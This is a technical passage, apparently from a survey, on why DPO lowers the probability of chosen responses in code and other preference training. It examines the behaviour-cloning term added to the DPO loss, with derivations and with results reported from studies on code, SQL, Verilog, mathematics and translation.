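In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) tracked probabilities as well as test scores. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 2,500 pairs, and every 100 updates they measured the log-probabilities of 500 chosen and rejected programs. DPO made both kinds of program less likely, especially the rejected ones. The lost probability went to the output that was already most likely, as the squeezing effect predicts. The chosen programs also became less likely when SFT came before DPO.

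For the main comparison, they trained six models on 3,868 pairs from APPS. The programs came from people and from larger models, and all of them compiled. Training lasted at most five passes. These are the shares of 500 test problems that each model solved within five attempts:

| Model | Starting model | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
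| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

DPO alone improved five of the six models, though always by less than SFT did. Compared with SFT alone, running DPO after SFT left one model's score unchanged and lowered the other five by 0.2 to 2.4 points, where one point is five problems.

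Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B was one of the models in the tracking experiment, and DPO raised its score from 9.4% to 11.0% in the main comparison. The two experiments used separate runs, but together they suggest that a chosen program can lose probability without the model getting worse at code.

Some of the lost probability may go to better programs. When Yin and colleagues trained the six models to prefer faster code, adding DPO after SFT helped four of them solve more problems with programs that ran faster than the dataset's solution. They argue that DPO is more useful when the chosen response is not the best possible. DPO has less room to improve on a chosen program that already passes every test.

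### What separates the failures from the successes

The experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but they rule out some simple explanations. All the results below are for DPO without a supervised term:

| Experiment | Who wrote the pairs | Passes over the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | Dataset programs | 1 | Score fell from 15.2% to zero |
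| Xu and colleagues, APPS | The model, with some chosen programs from the dataset | 1 | Below SFT at every model size |
| Liu and colleagues, queries only | The model | Up to 8 | Failed queries rose from 2.0% to 19.6% in one model |
| Liu and colleagues, with reasoning | The model | Up to 8 | Failed queries fell from 7.6% to 5.1% in one model |
| Wang and colleagues, Verilog | The model | 10 | Compile rates mostly stable, with one drop of 10 points |
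| Wu and colleagues, repaired programs | GPT-4o | 3 | Average unchanged in one model and lower in two |
| Yin and colleagues, APPS | People and larger models | Up to 5 | Score rose in five of six models |

The source of the pairs does not predict the outcome on its own. The worst collapse came with programs the model had not written, but five of the six models in the study by Yin and colleagues improved on pairs of that kind. On-policy pairs preserved syntax in most of the Verilog models but not in the SQL model. On CodeContests, the iterative version scored 3.2% rather than zero, so fresher pairs may have helped a little, but the result was still far below the SFT score.

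Within a single experiment, longer training is a plausible cause of the damage. Liu and colleagues found that the models that lost accuracy tended to get worse as DPO continued. On Spider, an easier SQL benchmark that yielded only 100 to 300 pairs, DPO changed the greedy accuracy of their three test models by at most 0.6 points. Across experiments, however, longer training does not go with more damage. CodeContests performance collapsed after one pass, while most Verilog models still had high compile rates after ten passes. Training on the repaired programs took about 1,400 updates, several times as many as training on the SQL pairs, and used a high learning rate, yet the model improved on HumanEval.

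Only Liu and colleagues compared training with and without written reasoning, and the version with reasoning was clearly more stable. But reasoning is not required, because the Verilog models learned to write better code without it.

The studies also differ in whether the rejected programs were well-formed. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with code that failed to compile, and Yin and colleagues used only programs that compiled. Both mostly avoided serious damage, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the only Verilog model also trained on syntax-error pairs, did worse with them. This suggests removing malformed rejected programs before DPO, or at least testing whether removing them helps. Doing so probably would not have prevented the SQL failure, because only 2.0% of that model's queries failed to run before DPO, so few of its rejected queries are likely to have been malformed.

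## What the behaviour-cloning term adds to the objective

The behaviour-cloning term makes the training loss depend on the probability of the chosen response itself, and not only on the margin. With the weight α (alpha), the combined loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

A common variant divides the supervised loss by the number of tokens in the chosen response, |y_w|:

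$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The term needs almost no extra computation, because the DPO loss already uses log π_θ(y_w|x).

The same α gives the supervised loss a very different weight in the two formulas. A 200-token response with probability 0.9 per token has a supervised loss of 21 without the division and 0.105 with it, so for this response an α of 1 in the second formula is equivalent to an α of 0.005 in the first. Dividing by length also gives a token in a 50-token response four times the weight of a token in a 200-token response, so a closing bracket gets the least weight in the longest programs.

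The behaviour-cloning term increases sharply when the probability of a single token in the chosen response collapses. If the probability of a closing bracket falls from 0.99 to 0.0001, the supervised loss rises by 9.2 before it is divided by response length. In the DPO loss, an equal fall in log-probability anywhere in the rejected response cancels this change completely.

### Deriving the term as a constraint

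The combined loss comes from minimising the preference loss while keeping the model close to a given distribution of responses. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derived it this way for robot control. The method trains on pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and DPO is a special case in which each stretch is a single action and both start from the same state.

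They faced the same problem, which is that the preference loss does not fully determine the policy's probabilities. In their example there are three possible actions, and the dataset compares only the first two, each of which wins half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same preference loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second policy takes the third action, which is never compared in the dataset, 80% of the time.

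One of their variants therefore adds a constraint. If μ is the distribution to stay close to and ε is a small positive number, the problem becomes:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] < \epsilon$$

A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a problem without a constraint. It is a number λ ≥ 0 that multiplies the constrained quantity, which then joins the loss. The KL divergence has two parts:

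$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log \mu(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first part does not depend on the model's parameters, so it does not affect training. The second part is the supervised loss on responses drawn from μ. If μ is the distribution of chosen responses, λ corresponds to α and the result is the combined loss. In the three-action example, if μ gives the first two actions a probability of 0.5 each, the supervised loss is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second.

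This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. The RLHF version averages over the trained model's responses, so calculating it requires sampling from the model. The version here averages over responses from μ, so a fixed dataset is enough.

Unlike the constraint, which has no effect while the model satisfies it, the supervised term with a fixed α pushes up the probability of the chosen response at every step, even when that response is already more likely than it was in the reference model. Hejna and colleagues chose a different regulariser for their main method because it performed best in their experiments. It gives the less preferred behaviour a smaller weight in the loss.

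### CPO, which drops the reference model

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, brought the constraint to language models, using it for machine translation. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who ran the CodeContests experiment.) They used the chosen translations as μ and set the multiplier to 1. They treated each chosen translation as having probability 1 under μ, which makes the KL divergence exactly −log π_θ(y_w|x). The constraint then requires the geometric mean of the chosen responses' probabilities to stay above e^(−ε).

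Their method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), also replaces the reference model with one that gives every response the same probability. The two reference terms cancel, which leaves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The main benefit of dropping the reference model is saving memory and compute, since standard DPO keeps two models in memory and runs both on every pair. But the preference part of the CPO loss depends on the gap between the two log-probabilities, rather than on how much training has changed that gap. Suppose the chosen response starts at −50 and the rejected one at −20, perhaps because the chosen one is longer. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss starts at 0.69, while the preference part of CPO starts at 3.05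 and has almost twice the gradient with respect to the gap.

The theoretical case for dropping the reference model is weak. In the paper's theorem, CPO's preference loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, when the reference is an ideal policy. The proof gives the chosen response a probability of 1 under that policy, so the rejected response must have a probability of zero. The constant is β times the average logarithm of the rejected response's probability, which makes it minus infinity. The theorem therefore does not establish that the two losses are close, and the support for CPO comes from its translation results.

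Only the supervised term in CPO fixes the level of the two log-probabilities, because the preference term leaves it undetermined, as DPO does. Xu and colleagues also added the supervised term to ordinary DPO, keeping the reference model, and this improved translation too.

### Two solutions with the same margin

The three-token example shows how the term selects between solutions. There, DPO moved the hidden state by (1, 0), and most of the probability went to the third token. A move of (1, 4) produces the same margin:

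| | Before | After moving (1, 0) | After moving (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen token | 0.400 | 0.117 | 0.758 |
| Rejected token | 0.200 | 0.021 | 0.139 |
| Third token | 0.400 | 0.862 | 0.103 |
| Margin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Supervised loss | 0.92 | 2.15 | 0.28 |

The extra 4 in the second coordinate adds 4 to the scores of both the chosen and the rejected token and nothing to the score of the third. The DPO loss is therefore the same for both moves, but the supervised loss is much lower for (1, 4), so any positive α makes (1, 4) the better solution.

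However, the bad move can still lower the combined loss if α is too small. Moving by (1, 0) lowers the DPO loss by 0.049 and raises the supervised loss by 1.23, so the combined loss falls when α is below about 0.04. Training takes small steps and can start in a bad direction, so the size of α matters even though the combined loss ranks these two solutions correctly for any positive α.

### When the chosen response gains probability

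The overlap condition extends easily to the combined loss. As before, g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, η is the learning rate, and m is the margin. Let s = σ(−βm), which is 0.5 at the start of training and approaches zero as the margin widens. Let a be the effective weight of the supervised term, which is α without division by length and α/|y_w| with it. One training step then moves the parameters by:

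$$\eta\left[\beta s\,(g_w - g_l) + a\,g_w\right]$$

To first order, the chosen response's log-probability changes by the inner product of this step with g_w:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\left[(\beta s + a)\|g_w\|^2 - \beta s\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right]$$

This is positive when:

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} < 1 + \frac{a}{\beta s}$$

The left side is the overlap ratio. With plain DPO, a is zero and the ratio has to be below 1. The supervised term raises that limit, by an amount that depends on the margin. These are the limits for a 200-token chosen response with α at 1 and β at 0.1:

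| Margin | s | Limit, divided by length | Limit, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 29 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 201 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 8.5 | about 1,500 |

When the behaviour-cloning term is divided by response length, it is weak early in training, when DPO's effect is strongest, and strong later. If the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the overlap ratio is 1.6. If the ratio stayed at 1.6, the chosen response would lose probability until the margin reached 24, then start to regain it. The rejected gradient usually grows during training, which would delay the recovery. An early dip in the chosen log-probability therefore does not prove that the term has failed.

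If the supervised term is not divided by the response's length in tokens, it dominates from the first step. Cho and colleagues calculate that with α at 1 and β at 0.1, it pushes the chosen response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. At a margin of zero the factor is 20, and dividing by a length of 200 tokens reduces it to 0.1. Cho and colleagues warn that the undivided term's growing dominance can move the model far from the reference and lead to overfitting.

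A large behaviour-cloning weight a can also narrow the margin. In the three-token example, the supervised gradient at the start is (−0.6, 0.4). The second coordinate supplies what the DPO step lacks, but the margin depends only on the first, which is negative and so reduces it. The overlap ratio is 1.12/0.52 = 2.15, so the chosen token gains probability at the first step only if a is above 0.058. If a is above 0.083, the margin shrinks, because the rejected token gains proportionally more than the chosen one.

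More generally, when the overlap ratio is above 1, the chosen response rises and the margin grows only if:

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_w\|^2}{\|g_w\|^2} < \frac{a}{\beta s} < \frac{\|g_w - g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_w\|^2}$$

The lower limit is below the upper one unless the two gradients are parallel, which follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Some weight therefore achieves both aims at any given step. But the suitable range for a is proportional to s. If s drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and the gradients stay the same, the range in the three-token example drops from 0.058–0.083 to 0.0058–0.0083. A constant weight that suits the start of training then becomes large enough to narrow the margin. The narrowing partly corrects itself, since a narrower margin raises s and strengthens the DPO push again.

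These limits apply to a small step on one pair and to the log-probability of the whole response, so a closing bracket can still become less likely while the response as a whole becomes more likely. The supervised term also trains the model only to predict each token of the chosen response from the chosen tokens before it. In the `mean` function, it raises the probability of the correct indentation after `total += v`, but has no direct effect on the indentation after the faulty line `total = v`. A model that writes the faulty line may therefore still make a syntax error after it.

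### Protection against overrated responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the SQL experiments, reached the same loss from a different starting point in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They were concerned that a reward model will overrate some responses unlike any in the data, and that a language model trained to earn high rewards will drift towards them.

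Their remedy is to assume the worst about whatever the data leave open. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the preferences:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here 𝔼_π[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses, and 𝔼_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline, which in the paper's experiments is the distribution of chosen responses. Subtracting the baseline makes sense because preference data provide information only about differences in reward. The last term, L_data(r), is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function on the preference pairs, and κ is a positive constant that controls the strength of the pessimism.

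The earlier three-response example, now with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, shows why this helps. A policy that produces the first (chosen) response half the time and the third response the other half has a DPO loss of zero. But the third response appears in no pair, so a reward function can give it a very low score and still fit the data perfectly. Under that reward function, the policy does much worse than the baseline, which always produces the first response. A policy that always produces the first response matches the baseline under every reward function.

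Getting from this objective to the combined loss takes three steps:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, which certain conditions on the reward functions permit.
2. For each reward function, insert the best policy. This is the formula from the derivation of DPO, the reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled.
3. Rewrite the reward in terms of that policy. The rescaling terms cancel, and the baseline's reward becomes −β log π_θ of the baseline's responses, plus a constant.

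The result is the DPO loss plus κβ times the supervised loss on the baseline's responses. The pessimism thus reduces to the supervised term, with α = κβ. The theory also allows other baselines, such as responses from the initial model, as long as the preference data cover them.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward function is one of those under consideration, and all rewards lie between 0 and some number R.
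- The preference data cover the comparison between the baseline and the good policy that training should match. They need not cover bad responses.
- The set of reward functions is regular enough for the swap in step 1.
- The policy writes only responses that the reference model could write. This excludes the earlier example in which the reference model gave the third response a probability of exactly zero.

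Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below that of the good policy, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. However, the bound includes the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 when R is 5, a value that allows preferences as one-sided as 99.3%. Even with the factors for coverage and for the complexity of the reward functions set to 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of less than one unit of reward would take about 750 million pairs. The theorem justifies the form of the loss but guarantees little about a training run of ordinary size.

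The first assumption also fits code badly, because program tests favour the same program in a pair every time, which implies an infinite difference in reward. The basic argument still applies, since the data provide no information about malformed programs that appear in no pair. But the theory describes the best solution, not the training steps that lead to it, and it does not address the overlapping gradients that make chosen responses lose probability.

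Liu and colleagues set κ to 0.005 in their experiments with chat models. Since a = κβ, the limit on the overlap ratio becomes 1 + κ/s, which is only 1.01 at the start of training and 1.1 when s is 0.05. The chosen responses still ended up clearly more likely than under plain DPO, which suggests that many pairs were close to the boundary or that most of the benefit came late in training.

### Why the reference model and prior SFT are not enough

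The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they affect only s, which scales the push on each pair, and not its direction. For any single pair, DPO and the preference part of CPO therefore move the parameters in the same direction, g_w − g_l. Liu and colleagues note that β, too, changes the size of each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes the direction. In the three-token example, no choice of reference model or β would turn the move of (1, 0) into one of (1, 4).

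The choice of reference model can still change the outcome, as it did on APPS, because it affects how much each preference pair influences training relative to the others.

Prior SFT raises the chosen response's starting probability, but this may only delay the drop in that probability, as it did in the version of the three-token example where the third token started at 1%.

SFT can make the overlap condition harder to meet. As it raises the probability of the chosen tokens, the chosen gradient shrinks. If that gradient's length halves while the rejected gradient stays the same, the cosine between them above which the chosen response loses probability also halves, for instance from 0.5 to 0.25. The rejected gradient usually shrinks too, because the two responses share much of their text, so the net effect varies. Ren and Sutherland found that extra SFT on the chosen responses made probabilities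 fall faster during DPO. In robotics experiments by Hejna and colleagues, supervised training before preference learning helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

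## Measured effects of the term, and its limits

Researchers have mostly measured the behaviour-cloning term by its effect on accuracy. The most informative comparisons come from training the same model on the same pairs, with and without the term. In mathematics and translation, the term usually helped, sometimes by a lot. The few results for code show much smaller gains.

### Mathematics and science questions

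Pang and colleagues compared the two losses on three benchmarks: the grade-school problems described earlier (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). Llama-2-70b-chat wrote almost all the solutions in the pairs, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the dataset's. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They divided the supervised loss by response length, tried values of α from 0.25 to 2, and settled on 1. These are the shares of test questions answered correctly after one round:

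| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

DPO with the term scored highest on all three benchmarks, but for different reasons. On GSM8K it beat SFT by 7.9 points and plain DPO by 11.3, so neither half of the loss alone can account for the result. On MATH it beat plain DPO by 5.3 points but SFT by only 0.9, or 45 of 5,000 problems, so supervised training alone gave nearly all of the improvement over plain DPO. On ARC, plain DPO already worked well, and DPO with the term beat SFT followed by DPO by 1.3 points, or about 15 of 1,172 questions.

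On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, especially after prior SFT. On ARC and MATH, plain DPO barely raised it, while adding the behaviour-cloning term raised it noticeably. Plain DPO gained nothing on MATH even though the chosen solutions did not, on average, lose probability, so likelihood displacement can't fully explain that failure. Part of the term's benefit may come from the extra supervised training.

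The term's effect also depends on which text the supervised loss covers. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, accuracy rose to 63.5%, but the model's own correct solutions hardly became more likely. A supervised loss on other good answers may therefore do little to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling.

The accuracy scores depend partly on format. The prompt includes an instruction to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, in a layout that is easy to extract. A model that solved the problem but left out this line would probably get no credit. Lost formatting could therefore explain some of the accuracy gap between the two losses, but the scores do not separate such cases from wrong answers.

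Three further rounds, each with new pairs from the latest model, raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%. Pang and colleagues report a plain DPO result only for the first round, so the later gains do not measure the term's effect. They also caution that their model generated nearly all its own pairs, and that the term may or may not be necessary when the pairs come from other models. If unlikely rejected responses do the most damage, as the squeezing effect implies, the term should be needed more with pairs from other models.

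### Translation

Xu and colleagues, who introduced CPO, included text from other sources in their translation experiments. For each sentence, they collected one translation each from GPT-4, a human translator, and ALMA-13B-LoRA, the translation model they were about to train. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated all three. The highest-rated translation became the chosen response and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. The dataset had about 22,000 pairs, covering translation between English and five other languages in both directions. They trained for one pass over the data.

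KIWI-XXL and XCOMET also graded the trained models. Higher scores are better:

| Training | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO with the term | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
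| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

Adding the behaviour-cloning term to DPO raised all four scores, by between 1.06 and 2.67 points. Three of the four gains exceed 1.24 points, the difference between two systems at which either scale matches human judgement about 80% of the time.

In translation from English, SFT alone and DPO alone each made the model slightly worse, but the two losses together improved it. This is good evidence that the combination has an effect neither loss has alone. In translation into English, supervised training explains more of the gain. SFT alone raised the starting model's XCOMET score by 1.66 points, while DPO with the behaviour-cloning term raised it by 2.31.

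If the code follows the CPO paper's formula, the downward push on the rejected translation starts at about a twentieth of the upward push on the chosen one. The model still scored higher on all four measures than it had after SFT, so even a weak push away from the rejected translation appears to have helped.

They also retrained the model with each half of the CPO loss alone, and both versions did worse than the full loss. Unlike DPO, CPO has no reference model, so the version that adds the behaviour-cloning term to DPO is the more relevant test for developers who use DPO.

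The same scoring models picked the training pairs and graded the results, so a model could learn to raise its scores without translating better. However, SFT and plain DPO used the same pairs and did not raise the scores for translation from English. When Xu and colleagues picked pairs with only one of the two scorers, the other scorer's ratings also improved. Human raters gave the CPO model an average of 5.16 out of 6 on 400 Chinese sentences, against 4.86 for the starting model. That comparison supports CPO as a whole but does not measure the supervised term's contribution.

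In another experiment, they kept the supervised half of the loss but replaced the rejected translations with damaged copies of the chosen ones, made by deleting words at random and swapping neighbouring words. For translation from English, the CPO model's KIWI-XXL score fell from 85.74 to 83.13 and its XCOMET score from 94.05 to 92.80, almost back to the starting model's 92.76. The behaviour-cloning term evidently does not make up for badly made rejected responses. In the Verilog experiments, which used plain DPO, rejected designs with syntax errors also cancelled the gains from preference training.

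### Code and SQL

In the most direct test on code, an experiment by Wu and colleagues on repaired programs, adding the supervised term to plain DPO raised the average score by only 0.2 points. The two programs in each preference pair were nearly identical, so their gradients overlapped heavily. A weight on the supervised term that is large enough for more varied pairs may be too small for these.

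Liu and colleagues tried the term on text-to-SQL, as one of several attempts to rescue DPO before they turned to written reasoning. All the attempts used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and greedy decoding:

| Training | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| SFT | 58.8% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 59.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 57.6% |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 57.8% |
| KTO | 59.8% |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 60.0% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 57.4% |
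| DPO with written reasoning | 61.9% |

(KTO is a related method that learns from responses marked good or bad, without needing them in pairs.)

Adding the supervised loss gave a higher score than the other changes to the loss in this table, but the lead over plain DPO is one point, or about 15 of 1,534 questions, which could be due to chance. If there were 150 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. Adding written reasoning to the training data improved the score more, without changing the loss.

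This trial was also a poor test of whether the term repairs syntax, because plain DPO had not lowered this model's greedy accuracy and so there was little damage to repair. Liu and colleagues give no failure rate for the run with the supervised loss, so the term may or may not have lowered the share of failed queries from 19.6%.

### Measurements of form

The SQL and Verilog studies measured well-formedness, but only after SFT and after plain DPO. Wu and colleagues compared DPO with and without the behaviour-cloning term, but scored programs by whether they passed their tests. None of these studies reports how often code parses, compiles or runs both with and without the term.

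The nearest substitute comes from chat models. Cho and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or staying under a word limit. The strict score counts only replies that pass as written. The loose score also counts replies that pass after the checker removes emphasis marks or the first or last line, so some superficial formatting errors don't lower it.

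| Model | Training | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 25.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO with the term | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 74.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO with the term | 74.6% | 72.4% |

The term raised every score slightly. If it mainly protected format, the strict score should have risen more than the loose one. That happened in the 7B model, where the strict score rose by 1.25 points and the loose score by 0.34, but in the smaller model the loose score rose slightly more. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of this size are weak evidence. Many of the instructions also test comprehension of the request, and a reply can follow all of them and still contain code that does not parse.

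The log-probability curves cannot fill the gap either, because the total for a response can rise while a single structural token loses probability.

### Why developers use the term

Developers of several large models have adopted the term, and some said they did so to protect format. Meta added it to DPO for Llama 3 with a fixed weight of 0.2. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 among the models that use it, and say it is meant to preserve the desired formatting and keep the log-probability of the preferred answers from falling.

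*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025) describes a more limited use. Ant Group's Ling models, the largest of which has 290 billion parameters, went through two phases of DPO. The first aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following. The second aimed to make reasoning in mathematics and code more reliable, and in this phase the developers added the behaviour-cloning term with a weight of 0.05. They said they did this to keep good chosen responses from losing probability, and did not mention format as a reason.

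During DPO, the Ling developers noticed that responses were poorly organised and did not follow formatting instructions. They added a separate round of DPO on format alone, so they did not treat the term as a complete solution. They do not specify whether the term was active when these problems arose. If it was, a weight of 0.05 was not enough to prevent them; otherwise, the problems are another example of plain DPO damaging format.

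The published weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.05 are not directly comparable, because their effect depends on β and on whether the developers divided the loss by response length. If they did, then with β = 0.1 and a 200-token response, a weight of 0.05 would raise the limit on the overlap ratio from 1 to only 1.005 at the start of training. A weight this small could still matter late in training, when the DPO gradient has shrunk.

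That experienced teams use the term is some evidence that it is useful, since they could have dropped it if it caused trouble. But it is also easy to include, and a team may keep a harmless precaution without testing whether it works.

Other teams have done without it. Pang and colleagues note that Self-Rewarding Language Models, an earlier method in which a model judges its own answers, used standard DPO over several rounds. It brought clear gains in following general instructions and modest ones in reasoning. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, used plain DPO to compare sources of training data for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They first trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers, then on answers the model had written itself, with the same ranking model choosing the pairs each time:

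| Answers in the pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average AlpacaEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 13.6% | 1,623 characters |
| From the model itself | 23.7% | 17.6% | 2,198 characters |

(Both benchmarks report how often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer.)

The model's own answers gave better results, and more rounds of training raised the scores further. But answers grew 35% longer when the model wrote its own pairs, and longer still over repeated rounds. Shen and colleagues suspect this happens because DPO pushes too hard to separate two very similar answers. They did not check for malformed output, but a general collapse of format would probably have lowered the scores. Plain DPO can therefore work for chat, where a judge tolerates small faults that would stop a program.

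### Higher likelihood is not always better

The term raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, so it helps only if that likelihood was too low. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the best results tended to come from models that gave the chosen responses a moderate likelihood. The models that made the chosen responses most likely did less well, even when they also made the rejected responses least likely.

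Shi and colleagues also added the supervised loss to DPO, testing three values of β and four weights for the added loss. When the loss barely changed the likelihood of the preferred answers, output quality barely changed either, but when it raised that likelihood, quality could suffer. These results suggest that the term controls likelihood and that developers can set its weight too high as well as too low.

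Lost variety explains part of the harm, but models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions, where the answer had to match a known one. Code needs variety because a function can be designed in many ways, and precision because few tokens can follow an unfinished expression. A strong supervised term may therefore protect syntax while narrowing the range of solutions. This is an inference from the chat and factual results. One of the two training sets Shi and colleagues used contained code and SQL tasks, but they did not measure whether code was valid.

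The quality of the chosen responses also limits what the term can teach. DPO only requires the chosen response to be better than the rejected one, but the supervised loss trains the model to copy it. Even human-written responses can be poor targets. When Xu and colleagues checked a well-regarded set of human translations into English, KIWI-XXL rated their starting model's version higher 73% of the time, so a supervised loss on the human translations would often have trained the model towards the lower-rated text. They instead used the highest-rated of three versions as the chosen response. The same risk applies to code, since a chosen program may pass every test and still be slow or clumsy.

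### Too much weight on the supervised loss

Cho and colleagues object that a fixed weight on the behaviour-cloning term can let that term dominate training as the margin grows. Training then resembles ordinary SFT, which on GSM8K made incorrect solutions almost as likely as correct ones. DPO with the term made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. A developer who sets the weight too high risks losing this gap between correct and incorrect solutions.

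The effect of the behaviour-cloning term depends on its weight, α, as a map of the DPO loss for a single pair shows. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the map looks much like that of plain DPO. At 1, the loss also rewards making the chosen response more likely. At 10, it pulls the model far from the reference. These values apply to a single pair of whole-response probabilities and do not carry over directly to long programs.

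The 100-pass experiment with a small Qwen model also tested the term. With α at 1, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached zero. The trained model's KL divergence from the reference model reached 347. Despite its near-certainty about the training answers, the model produced a string of unrelated fractions when asked to solve x² + 3 = 12.

However, plain DPO moved even further from the reference in the same experiment, with a divergence of 372, and its answer to the equation also broke down into repetition, so the comparison does not suggest that the term made matters worse. The conditions were also extreme, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times those in Cho and colleagues' main experiments, where training lasted at most three passes.

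Under those ordinary conditions, any harm from the term was hard to detect. The term slightly improved both models' IFEval scores. On GSM8K, the half-billion-parameter model solved 26.9% of problems with the term and 27.5% without it, a difference of about seven problems.

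## Other remedies: different losses, tokens and data

A behaviour-cloning term adds a second loss to the unchanged DPO loss. Researchers have also rewritten the DPO loss, removed some tokens from it, and trained on different pairs. Few of them checked whether the output stayed well-formed, so most available results are accuracy or quality scores.

### Losses that change the balance within a pair

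Write Δ_w for the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the reference model, and Δ_l for the same change in the rejected response. The margin is then Δ_w − Δ_l. Four variants of DPO use the same two numbers differently:

| Loss | Formula for one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l))$ |
| DPOP | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)))$ |
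| APO-up | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l))-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)$ |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-f\Delta_l))$ |
| Bounded DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_w-\log(\rho e^{\Delta_l}+1-\rho)))$ |

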